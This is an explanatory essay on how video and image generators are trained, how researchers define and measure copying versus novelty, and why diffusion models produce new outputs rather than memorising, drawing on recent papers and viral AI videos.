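# Can the creative output of generative models be explained from their training?

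## How generative models are trained, and what explaining an output can mean

In late July 2026, the Instagram page "wonderfulworldai" posted an AI-generated video of a film crew shooting a miniature Miami as a huge wave destroys it. The clip had close to 700 million views within two days, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Pushes AI Video of Film Crew Shooting Miami Disaster* (2026).

The video's caption first claimed a hand-built set, a wave tank and months of work. Further down, it disclosed that the video was AI-made, apparently as an advertisement for the AI company Higgsfield. The footage came from a generative model, a program that has learned from examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. Developers train such models to reproduce the statistics of existing material, so it is odd that one would produce a scene nobody had filmed. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover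 Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*, the physicist Giulio Biroli says of image generators, "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize."

People who ask whether training explains the Miami clip may want any of at least five different things. These are easier to tell apart once the reader knows how a model is made and what happens between a typed request and a finished clip.

### Data and captions

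A model's training set is the collection of examples it learned from. For a current video model, this set is enormous, and developers process it heavily before training begins. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of open video models from Alibaba, describes this process in full. The Wan team drew on copyrighted material held in-house and on publicly accessible data, and ended up with billions of videos and images. Automatic filters removed blurred, overexposed and text-heavy items. They also removed anything that looked machine-generated, because the team had found that generated images could significantly degrade the model even when they made up less than 10% of the data. This first round of filtering removed about half the pool.

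The team then divided the remaining data into 100 clusters so that filtering would not eliminate rare subjects. People scored samples from each cluster on a scale of 1 to 5, and a model trained on their scores graded everything else. The team also sorted videos by movement. They sampled interviews and aerial shots, in which the subject hardly moves, less often, and excluded shaky amateur footage. Wan therefore reproduces the statistics of an edited collection. Some of the gloss by which people recognise generated video may come from the raters' preference for attractive images, though *Wan* reports no test of that.

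Each item also needs a written description, because the model learns to connect language with pictures from these descriptions during training. The text that accompanied images on the web was often too sparse for this, so the Wan team trained a separate model to write detailed captions. Its training data included pictures of thousands of celebrities, landmarks and film characters, and clips labeled for camera angle and movement. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) uses a video captioning model that writes 250 to 300 words per clip about the subject's appearance, actions and expressions, as well as the surroundings, camera work and visual style. When a request for a slow tracking shot works, it is largely because captions have paired those words with that kind of footage many times.

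### Learning to remove noise

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or clip by removing the noise in steps. *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026) describes the training using cat photos as an example. Noise is added to real samples until they are unrecognisable, and a neural network learns to undo this step by step. The network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. The large version of Wan has 14 billion of them. The network learns through small adjustments to the weights that reduce the formula's errors.

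Wan uses a variant named flow matching. Let x₁ be a training clip and x₀ a draw of pure random noise of the same size. The procedure picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at t = 1 it is the clip. The straight route from one to the other has a constant velocity, v = x₁ − x₀. The network receives only the mixture, the time t and the caption c, and has to estimate v. Training lowers the average of the squared error

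‖u(x_t, c, t; θ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

where u is the network's estimate and θ stands for its weights. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a clip were a single number, 3, and the noise draw were −1. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25·3 + 0.75·(−1) = 0, and the correct velocity is 4. A point that starts at 0 and moves at velocity 4 for the remaining 0.75 of the time arrives at 3.

But other pairs of clip and noise could also have produced this 0. The estimate with the smallest squared error is therefore the average of x₁ − x₀ over all the pairs that give this value, weighted by how likely each pair is. When the mixture is mostly noise, the average covers a very wide range of clips and points only towards what they have in common. As the noise decreases, fewer clips remain plausible and the direction becomes more specific.

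Theorists usually work with the score function, ∇ log p_t(x). At each noise level, it gives the direction in which the probability density of noisy samples rises fastest, which is the direction a noisy sample should move to become more like the data. The ideal velocity can be computed from it: u = (x + (1 − t)·∇ log p_t(x)) / t. Chen compares the score function to a force field that pulls gas particles, scattered across a room, into a meaningful shape.

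To generate something, the software starts with fresh noise, then repeatedly runs the network to get a velocity and moves the sample a short way along it. Wan takes about 50 such steps. No step looks up a training example, and the training set affects the output only through the network's weights.

### How a prompt steers the result

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into a sequence of numerical vectors. In each block of the Wan network, a mechanism called cross-attention weights each piece of the prompt by its relevance to each region of the noisy clip, then adds information from the prompt to that region using those weights. The network learned to predict velocities with captions as input, so changing the prompt changes the direction in which the same noise moves.

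Most systems then exaggerate the effect, with a method that goes by the name of classifier-free guidance. At each step the software runs the network once with the prompt and once without, and pushes the sample further along the difference:

u = u_without + w·(u_with − u_without), with w greater than 1

A larger w ties the output more closely to the prompt but usually reduces variety. Someone chooses w when using the model, and it is not part of the training set.

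Users seldom type 300 words, so developers often put another model between the user and the generator. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a rewriter that converts brief prompts into the structured format of the training captions. *WanPE* (2026) goes further by building its rewriter's training data from real footage. A captioning model describes a clip of up to 30 seconds, shot by shot with timestamps. The pipeline then uses the description to generate a request that a user might have typed, and the rewriter learns to produce the description from that request. If such a system turns a one-line request into a well-paced sequence of shots, part of the pacing may come from the rewriter, which has its own training set.

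### From still pictures to clips

A video model has to produce good single frames and keep objects and movement consistent between them. Wan first compresses each clip with an autoencoder, a network that shrinks it by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width, and removes noise only in the compressed version. Five seconds of video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 16 frames per second become 75,600 positions on a grid of space and time. The model removes noise from all of them together rather than one frame at a time, and each position can draw on information from earlier and later moments. The model learns movement as a pattern across the whole grid, much as an image model learns which textures go with which outlines.

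Training on long, high-resolution clips from the start was slow and unstable, so the Wan team began with low-resolution still images. They then trained on images and five-second clips together and raised the resolution in stages.

### Post-training

Post-training follows the main run and often pushes a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Wan was trained further with the same objective on better material: millions of curated images, some ranked in the top 20% by a scoring model and some collected by hand, and millions of videos that had scored well for picture and movement. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), which describes a model that produces video with matching sound, lists a longer sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. The survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) explains what each of these does in video models generally. Fine-tuning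 adapts the model with selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs receive scores, often from a reward model that stands in for human judgement, and training adjusts the weights to favour outputs that score well. Distillation transfers what a slow model has learned to a faster one.

Reinforcement learning matters most to the question of whether training explains a model's output. It adjusts the model's weights toward outputs that people approve of, so the model no longer aims only to match the statistics of its training clips. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on its video model, mentions a study in which evaluators tried to tell the model's clips from real ones, and the results were used to tune the model's aesthetics. Viewers' taste can therefore influence a model well before the public sees any of its clips.

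Most text models work differently. A language model predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and training raises the probability it gives to the word that actually came next. To write, the software picks a word at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each word therefore involves chance, whereas an image model typically gets most or all of its randomness from noise at the start. A theory of novelty in image models may not apply to language models, and Quanta Magazine notes that language models also appear creative without the design features on which one such theory rests.

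### What an output depends on

Two lines state the dependence exactly:

θ = Train(D, A, s)

y = Generate(θ, p, r, ε)

Here D is all the data from every stage, including captions and human ratings. A is the training code, including the network design, objective and schedule. The random seed s fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and the noise draws during training. The output y depends on the weights θ, the prompt p as it reaches the model, any reference material r, and the starting noise ε. The weights include those of the text encoder and the autoencoder, so D also includes the data used to train them. The Wan team left both unchanged while training the main network. Settings such as w and the number of steps belong to Generate, and rounding differences between machines can slightly change y.

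Substituting the first line into the second resolves the crude form of the dispute, because it shows that every output y depends on the training data D, but not on training alone. Even with an empty prompt and no reference material, a different ε gives a different picture.

The formula does not show how much each input contributes, which varies widely. A reference clip is a video that the user gives to the model, and the output follows its motion or framing. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to three reference clips, nine images and three audio clips. Such material can enter the mathematics in the same place as the prompt. *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025) uses a single condition c to represent the features of both the text and the reference images.

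Its effect on the result can be decisive. Earlier in 2026, a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop went viral as a demonstration of what AI could do. According to Futurism's *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*, it was an AI reskin of existing footage of two performers fighting in front of a green screen. The choreography therefore came from that footage, not from action films in the training set. The "Hotel Lobby" videos of September 2026 likewise kept the movements and sound of a real performance by the rappers Quavo and Takeoff but changed who appeared to be performing, as Complex's *Quavo and Takeoff's "Hotel Lobby" Performance Has Become a Viral AI Meme* explains.

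A person also decides which outputs the public sees. *This Cannes Film Cost $500,000 to Make. $400,000 Was AI Compute Costs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, gives Higgsfield's figures for *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film it generated. (The festival told Futurism that the film was not in its official programme.) The first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations, of which 253 shots were kept, or about 64 attempts per shot. The prompts averaged 3,000 words. These figures come from a company with tools to sell, and they mix the effect of new noise with that of reworded prompts. Even so, they are evidence of a step that neither line of the formula contains, the choice of which y to keep.

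### Five questions

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen gives a contrastive account of explanation, in which a "why" question is incomplete until we specify the alternatives. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of leaving it alone. An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) develops a counterfactual account, in which an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if some factor had been different. Both accounts help with the Miami clip, because the meaning of "explained from training" depends on which alternative we compare the clip with and which factor we imagine changing.

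**Why does the model make new things at all?** Explaining why the model generates a new clip instead of copying a training clip requires a theory of how networks learn from finite data. That theory would apply equally if the wave had hit Lisbon, so it doesn't explain why the clip shows Miami.

Anyone who has the weights, prompt, reference material and noise can predict a model's output by running the program again. This produces the same clip, apart from rounding differences, but doesn't help us understand it. A more demanding kind of prediction would derive the output from the training set, the noise and a few known principles, without using the trained network. Quanta Magazine reports that the physicists Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli attempted this for image models. Before the noise is drawn, the best possible prediction is a range of likely clips.

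Attribution is the task of identifying the training examples on which a given output depends. Woodward's account fits it closely, and the matching experiment is the leave-one-out test, in which researchers remove one unit of the training data, retrain the model with everything else the same, and check whether the output changes. The unit might be a clip, a film or a director's whole work, and the answer may differ with the choice. Retraining a large model for each candidate would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate the test. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions in which a training clip and a query video would push the model's weights, counting moving regions most heavily. The paper calls the role of data in shaping motion "poorly understood", and its own study covers only the clips used in fine-tuning.

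**What computation inside the model produced it?** In Digital Camera World's *It finally happened*, a photographer describes being fooled by what appears to be the same wave video before noticing, on a second viewing, a cameraman with two right arms. Presumably few people in any training set look like that. A list of influential clips would probably explain little about the extra right arm, but an account of how the network coordinates the two sides of a body might explain more. Anyone who has the weights can inspect every multiplication that produced the arm, but a record of billions of multiplications is not an explanation a person can follow.

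**Why do people respond to it?** Here we need to explain why the clip got 700 million views rather than seven hundred. Training can't explain that difference, because the same model, with the same weights, can also produce clips that hardly anyone watches. Training may well have made the wave convincing, and the clip might have failed without that, but to explain its spread we still have to identify something the ignored clips lacked. Jeremy Carrasco, who investigates synthetic content, blames Instagram's recommendation algorithm for rewarding confusion and angry comments, PetaPixel reports.

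Answering one of these questions can leave the others almost entirely open. Landymore (2026), in *This Specific AI Video Is Tearing Society Apart*, describes the argument over a surreal, pastel-coloured short film by the YouTube creator GLUMLOT. One widely shared reply asked, "Which movie did AI steal this aesthetic from?" Landymore compares the short to Alejandro Jodorowsky's *The Holy Mountain* (1973). Suppose a leave-one-out test supported that comparison, with a model trained without Jodorowsky's film giving a much plainer result from the same prompt and noise. That would answer the question in the reply, but it would not show whether the short reproduces any of Jodorowsky's shots or only shares his palette, or how the network got from his film to the short. It also would not explain why viewers disagreed, since those who took the short as proof that AI can make art and those who dismissed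 it as "visual candy" were watching the same film, made from the same sources.

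## What makes an output new rather than a copy

The person who replied that the look of GLUMLOT's short film was stolen treated a shared palette as a kind of copy. A computer scientist would more likely compare the short with *The Holy Mountain* frame by frame and, finding no match, call it new. They would be using different definitions of "copy", and any count of copies depends on which definition the researchers use.

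### Novelty, fidelity and creativity

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, separate two properties that are often given the same name. Novelty is the absence of copying, and fidelity is how well a model's outputs match the quality and variety of real data. Generalisation means having both. A model can have perfect novelty without any fidelity by producing pure noise, or high fidelity without any novelty by reproducing its training pictures.

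Anyone with access to the training set can check whether a single picture is new by searching the set for a match. Fidelity, however, is a property of a model's outputs as a group. A model that produced the same excellent photograph of a horse every time would score badly, because real photographs vary. Fidelity is usually scored with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network converts thousands of generated and real pictures into lists of numbers, and the FID measures how far apart the two collections are.

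FID, which measures how close a set of generated images is to a set of real ones, cannot show whether the generated images are new or copied. Marion and Wu tracked the FID of small image models as they went from making new pictures to copying, and measured it against both the training images and test images the models had never seen. The two scores stayed nearly the same throughout. The training and test images come from the same source and lie close together, so a set of copies is about equally near to each.

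A model can have both novelty and fidelity without being creative. *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, 2012) requires originality and effectiveness, meaning that a thing must be new and valuable. Originality is close to novelty, but fidelity is a poor measure of value. If a model trained only on French academic paintings from before 1860 produced something like a Monet, its fidelity would fall, but many people would value the picture precisely because it departed from the data. A flawless stock photograph of a handshake, by contrast, has high fidelity but little value.

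The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds surprise as a third requirement in *The Creative Mind* (second edition, 2004). She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Novelty in the machine-learning sense is closer to the first, because it is relative to one model's training set. An output can be new in this sense and still duplicate a picture that the developers never collected.

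### Boden's three kinds

Boden sorts creativity by how the new idea arises. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as collage and poetic imagery do. The Miami clip, which combines a film crew, a miniature city and a giant wave, is an example. Exploratory creativity finds untried possibilities within the rules of a conceptual space, Boden's term for a structured style of thinking such as a school of painting. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Her examples include Schoenberg abandoning the home key in music and Kekulé closing a string of carbon atoms into a ring.

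Whether models reach the third kind, transformation, is disputed. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi argue in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) that training a model to follow the existing distribution of text makes surprising results unlikely and does not lead to transformation. The argument also applies to diffusion models, which are likewise trained to match their data. Their weights also stay fixed during generation, so no output can change the space from which the next one comes.

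Whether a model can transform a space, in Boden's sense, depends on whose space is meant. Everything a model generates is by definition within the range of what it can generate, but an output may still break a rule of a human genre. Boden herself was open to machine transformation. *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998) discusses a graphics program by Karl Sims that made random changes to its own image-generating code, sometimes producing images that looked nothing like their predecessors. People chose which images survived. Geraint Wiggins, who formalised Boden's account in 2006, treats transformation as exploration in a space of possible spaces, which makes the barrier look less absolute.

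The objection seems right about a model running alone with fixed weights. It is weaker against a model combined with a user who notices an odd result, keeps it and builds on it. Boden expected that judging new ideas would be harder for machines than generating them, and the makers of *Hell Grind* still did the judging themselves.

### How researchers measure copying

A test for copying needs a score for how alike two items are and a threshold at which they count as the same. The simplest score compares pixels:

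ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) counted a large generated image as extracted if its root-mean-square pixel difference from a training image was within 0.15, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Shifting or mirroring a copy can push the difference past such a threshold, although a person would still recognize the copy at once.

The score also produces false matches. When Nasr and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.05 on a collection of tiny photographs, nearly all the "copies" were blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore compared each generated picture's distance to its nearest training image with its distances to the 50 nearest. One picture lay 0.06 from its nearest neighbour, but many other pictures of blue sky were about as close. Another, which was a copy, lay 0.07 from its nearest neighbour and more than 0.2 from almost everything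 else.

Most later work compares features instead. A network turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar vectors. Software then finds the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The standard network for this, SSCD, was trained to match images with edited versions of themselves, so it can often match a copy that has been cropped or recoloured.

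Researchers choose the SSCD score above which an output counts as a copy. Marion and Wu set this threshold at 0.6. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) used 0.5 in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 0.4 for video frames in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*. A picture that scores 0.55 is therefore a copy under the 0.5 threshold but new under the 0.6 threshold.

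Comparing images by a single vector each can also miss a collage. If a generated picture combines a car copied from one photograph with a tree copied from another, its vector can't be very close to those of both photographs, because two photographs with nothing in common have vectors that are far apart. Somepalli and colleagues addressed this by cutting the vectors into chunks and taking the best match between corresponding chunks. Even a good match doesn't show that the training image caused the output. Dai and Gifford (2026) found in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that an output often does not depend on the training image it most resembles.

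The usual way to measure copying in text is to check whether each run of, say, ten words in the output also occurs in the training text. If the runs are short, the check flags stock phrases, and if they are long, it misses paraphrase. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?* (2021) that early models' text was less novel than human writing in small units, such as pairs of related words, but at least as novel in overall sentence structure. The models still occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match, but they could still extract memorised text with slight alterations.

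A test for copying in video should check motion as well as appearance. Chen and colleagues count a clip's content as memorised if any of its frames replicates a training frame or image. For motion, they compute optical flow, which gives each pixel an arrow showing where it moves from one frame to the next. They measure how similar the arrows are at corresponding positions in the generated and training clips, average the similarity over three consecutive steps, and count the motion as memorised if the highest average exceeds 0.5. They exclude camera pans and nearly still scenes because their motion looks alike even in unrelated videos.

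That filter raised the motion test's agreement with human judges from 0.63 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. *VidLeaks* (2026) nonetheless calls pixel-level motion comparison unreliable, arguing that video models learn loose textures of movement rather than exact paths. It instead runs the same prompt repeatedly and measures how consistently the scene develops, since prompts for memorised clips give steadier results.

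### How often models copy

Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, an open image model, using 9,000 random captions from its training data. About 170 of the pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 for similarity to a training image. Many of these matched only part of the training image, such as its background. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate was probably higher. Adding the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time.

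Nasr and colleagues searched for near-identical copies of whole images. They chose the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, because duplicated images are much more likely to be memorised, and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. The model reproduced 94 training images within the 0.15 limit, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. The same procedure recovered a higher proportion from Imagen, a larger model from Google, which reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. Imagen also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, each of which appeared there only once.

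Dai and Gifford cite this experiment for the claim that production models generate near-identical copies at a rate of around one in a million. The figure appears to come from dividing the roughly 100 recovered images by 175 million outputs. But the 100 are distinct training images, and each was generated several times. The search was designed to flag an image only when at least 10 of the 500 attempts agreed, so near-copies would make up at least about one in 190,000 outputs. The choice of prompts pushed the rate above that of ordinary use, while the search could miss a copy that appeared only once or twice. Neither number measures how often people get near-copies when they type their own requests into a current commercial model.

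The two studies report different rates of copying, 1.88% and one in a million, mostly because they define a copy differently. In the first study, an output that reuses a sofa from a training image counts as a copy, while in the second almost the entire picture has to match.

Chen and colleagues collected 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public collection of stock footage, and tested four open video models trained on it. The table gives the share of generated clips that crossed each threshold.

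| Model | Memorised content | Memorised motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.02% | 33.10% |
| LaVie | 20.21% | 25.25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.81% | 19.25% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.93% | 22.68% |

All four models crossed the motion threshold more often than the content threshold. Some of the motion matches may be due to ordinary physics, since one of the paper's examples of memorised motion is a flag rippling around a fixed logo, and flags tend to ripple alike. The models are also several generations old, and the prompts were chosen to provoke copying. Still, a test of appearance alone would have missed much of the resemblance. ModelScope also reproduced still images from the collection used to train its underlying image model.

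### Influence without copies

A model may never reproduce a training picture and still treat it differently from one it has not seen. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorisation. They added the same amount of noise, σ, to training images and to unseen images, had the model reconstruct both, and compared the average squared errors:

G(σ) = (L_unseen(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

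G is the difference between a model's denoising error on unseen images and on training images, divided by the training error. If the error is 10 on training images and 12 on unseen ones, G is 0.2. Every model tested had a clear gap at intermediate noise levels. The gap is smaller at the extremes because the model can only guess at an average for both groups when the noise is very heavy, and has little to guess when it is very light. The gap grew with longer training and larger models, and shrank with larger training sets.

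Kaiser and Kollmann then looked for a similar bias during generation. Partway through removing noise, a model has an estimate of the finished picture. They compared these estimates with the 20 nearest training images and the 20 nearest unseen images of the same class, using features that reflect what a picture shows. The estimates were closer to the training images on average, and more so in larger and longer-trained models. Yet they did not move away from the unseen images as training went on. A model's pictures can thus become more realistic while depending more on its training images.

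An output can therefore be new, in the sense that no match has been found, and still be biased towards particular examples. How much the bias matters is less clear. The experiments covered only image models that take a category, such as "peacock", instead of a written prompt, and Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how the bias relates to copying in finished pictures.

### Three hard cases

A picture can repeat an earlier one in its subject, style, layout or exact surface. *From Gist to Verbatim* (Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some of these similarities appeared at different stages of training. The researchers kept the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fixed and trained only a small set of numbers, which steers the model much as a prompt does, to make it reproduce one chosen image. Early on, the outputs shared the target's style but showed other subjects.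 Later they showed the right subject in varying poses, clothes and light. The model produced the same picture from every draw of noise only towards the end. Across 30 images, surface similarity to the target typically took about 21 times as many training steps to get halfway to its final value as similarity in meaning did.

The team deliberately induced this recall, mostly using targets the model had generated itself, so we can learn little from the experiment about how accidental copying begins. But it shows that producing the same subject in the same style and producing the same picture are separate stages, with a wide range of outputs between them.

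A picture of a famous character in a new scene is only partly new. If a user asks for a well-known cartoon mouse running a launderette, the setting, pose and arrangement of pixels may all be new, but the character is not. In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, and the joke depends on viewers recognising the mouse. Under the object-level definition that Somepalli and colleagues use, the mouse would count as copied only if it appeared just as it does in some training image. Nasr and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama that they did not count as memorised because its distance from every training image was more than 0.3. American copyright law can protect a character apart from any single drawing of it, so a picture may count as new under every test described here and still infringe.

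When a model renders new content in an artist's style, the subject and layout should be new, but the model sometimes reproduces the artist's layout too. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the titles of paintings and the names of about 20 artists. Some outputs were close to known paintings, and others shared only the style. Even when they cut a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave* to little more than "painting" and "wave", the outputs kept the structure of his wave. An output that shares only the style is exploratory in Boden's sense, though it explores somebody else's conceptual space. Somepalli and colleagues left style out of their definition of copying because judgements of style are highly subjective and style typically isn't grounds for an infringement claim. Even if their detector found no copying, that would therefore not settle the complaint about GLUMLOT's palette.

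In the reverse case, a video copies an existing dance but shows new performers, as in the "Hotel Lobby" clips. A detector that compares frames may well find no match, since the faces and clothes have changed. An optical-flow test compares motion at each position in the frame, so it could detect the match if the new performers occupy the same part of the frame. It would probably miss the same choreography filmed from the other side of the room.

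These clips also show a gap in the definition of novelty, which compares an output only with the training set, not with a reference clip. A "Hotel Lobby" video counts as fully novel, however closely it follows Quavo and Takeoff's performance, unless that performance was also in the training data.

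## Why a model trained to copy its data does not copy it

The main training run only lowers the error that a network makes when it removes noise from existing examples, so nothing in the objective favours new pictures over old ones. Giulio Biroli's remark that perfect image generators "should just memorize" follows from this objective by a short calculation. The same calculation shows where a real network must fall short of perfection to produce anything new.

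### The exact score function

If we divide the flow-matching mixture x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀ by t, we get the training clip x₁ at full size plus noise with standard deviation σ = (1 − t)/t. Theorists often prefer this form. Generation starts at a large σ and lowers it towards zero, and at each σ the network estimates the clean example from a noisy x.

As with the velocity, the best estimate is a weighted average of the possibilities. A finite training set offers only N candidates, a₁ to a_N, and Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write the average exactly (their symbols differ slightly):

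m(x, σ) = Σ wᵢ·aᵢ

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − aⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Each weight wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of aᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The exact score function is (m − x)/σ², which points from the sample's current position x towards the weighted average m. No other function achieves as low a training error.

The weights become very unequal as the noise falls. Suppose the squared distances from x to two training examples differ by 1. At σ = 1 the nearer example has about 1.6 times the weight of the other. At σ = 0.5 it has 7.4 times the weight, and at σ = 0.2 about 270,000 times. The sample also moves towards the example with the most weight, which increases that weight further. By the end one example has practically all the weight, and the sample lands on it.

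*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) describes this geometrically. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to an image with d pixel values almost always moves it a distance of about σ√d, so the noisy versions of each training image form a thin shell around it. When σ is large, the shells overlap and a sample could belong to many of them. As σ falls, the shells shrink and separate until the sample lies on only one.

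This happens well before the end of generation. For 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, Dodson and colleagues calculate that a single photograph will typically have at least 95% of the weight once σ is below about 2.25. Their models start at σ = 80 and go down to 0.002.

### Two training points

Chen explains the effect with a training set of just two numbers, +1 and −1. The formula then reduces to

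m(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. Take x = 0.2, which is slightly nearer to +1. When σ = 1, the noise is so heavy that +1 gets only 60% of the weight, and the best guess is 0.20. The guess rises to 0.66 at σ = 0.5 and to 1.00 at σ = 0.2.

A real sample would move away from 0.2 as the noise fell. The table shows the path of a sample that is at 0.2 when σ = 1 and then moves according to the exact score function.

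| Noise σ | Best guess if x stayed at 0.2 | Actual position of the sample | Best guess at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The sample reaches 0.87 at σ = 0.1 and ends at 1. Every sample that starts above zero ends at +1 and every one that starts below zero ends at −1, so the starting noise determines only which training example comes out.

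At low noise, the exact best guess is almost a step, −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. In *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, Chen (2025) works out what happens if the network learns a ramp instead. The guess becomes x/(1 − δ) between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, and stays at −1 or +1 outside that range. Here δ shrinks in proportion to σ, and for simplicity we can set δ = σ.

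At σ = 0.5 the ramp runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the guess for a sample at 0.2 is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. By σ = 0.2 the sample has moved to 0.32 and the ramp has widened to run from −0.8 to 0.8, so the guess is still 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. The sample ends at 0.4, which is not in the training set.

Even with the ramp, the model still copies training points. For example, a sample at 0.6 when σ = 0.5 is already beyond the ramp and ends at +1. If samples at that noise level are distributed like noisy training data, about 84% of them end on one of the two training points, and the other 16% end between them.

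Chen attributes the ramp to weight decay, a common training method that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. In a small network with one input, keeping the weights small amounts to limiting the learned function's total bending, ∫|f″(x)| dx. A steep step bends sharply at both ends, and a ramp bends less. The ramp also adds little training error, because at low noise few noisy examples fall between the two points. But Chen found similar smoothing in networks trained without weight decay, so there must be other causes.

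### Too little capacity

A network may be too small to represent a function that bends sharply around every training example. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) hypothesises that a standard model lacks the capacity to memorise all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, and reports noticeable copying when the training set is cut to 5,000 or 2,000. In the experiments in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025), copying increased with network size and decreased with training set size. Weight decay and pruning (removing part of the network) also reduced it.

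Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, tested the idea on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They trained models with 6.7 million to 83 million weights on sets of 10 to 100,000 images. For each combination of model size and set size, they trained four models on separately drawn images and estimated how much a generated picture reveals about which model made it. One picture is enough to identify its model if the models copy, but it reveals almost nothing if they have all learned what the photographs have in common.

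This dependence on the particular training images fell as the dataset grew past a critical size, which was roughly proportional to the width of the network. Just past that size, the pictures were new but blurred. They became realistic only with still more data, so lacking the capacity to copy was not enough for a model to produce good new pictures.

Limited capacity must be part of the reason in the largest systems. Wan has 14 billion weights and was trained on billions of videos and images, so it has fewer than ten weights per item, far too few to store them all. But a network that cannot store everything may still store some items, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* by recovering copies of training images from Stable Diffusion. Limited capacity also cannot explain why a network large enough to copy its whole training set produces new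 pictures for much of its training.

### Stopping before copying begins

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained such networks, with about half a billion weights, on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Every model produced new pictures at first and copies later. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. Just before it began copying, the model trained on 16,384 photographs had its best FID, 5.4, and a copy rate of 0%.

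In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin, Biroli and colleagues measured the timing more closely. They trained a network with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. The quality of the output levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and nearly ten million for 32,768. On these figures, good new faces are possible only with more than about 330 training images, and each added image lengthens the period between good output and copying. Wider networks reached both stages sooner by the same proportion.

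A larger training set delays copying even when the network sees each face just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the entire training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps, all the networks had seen each of their faces the same number of times.

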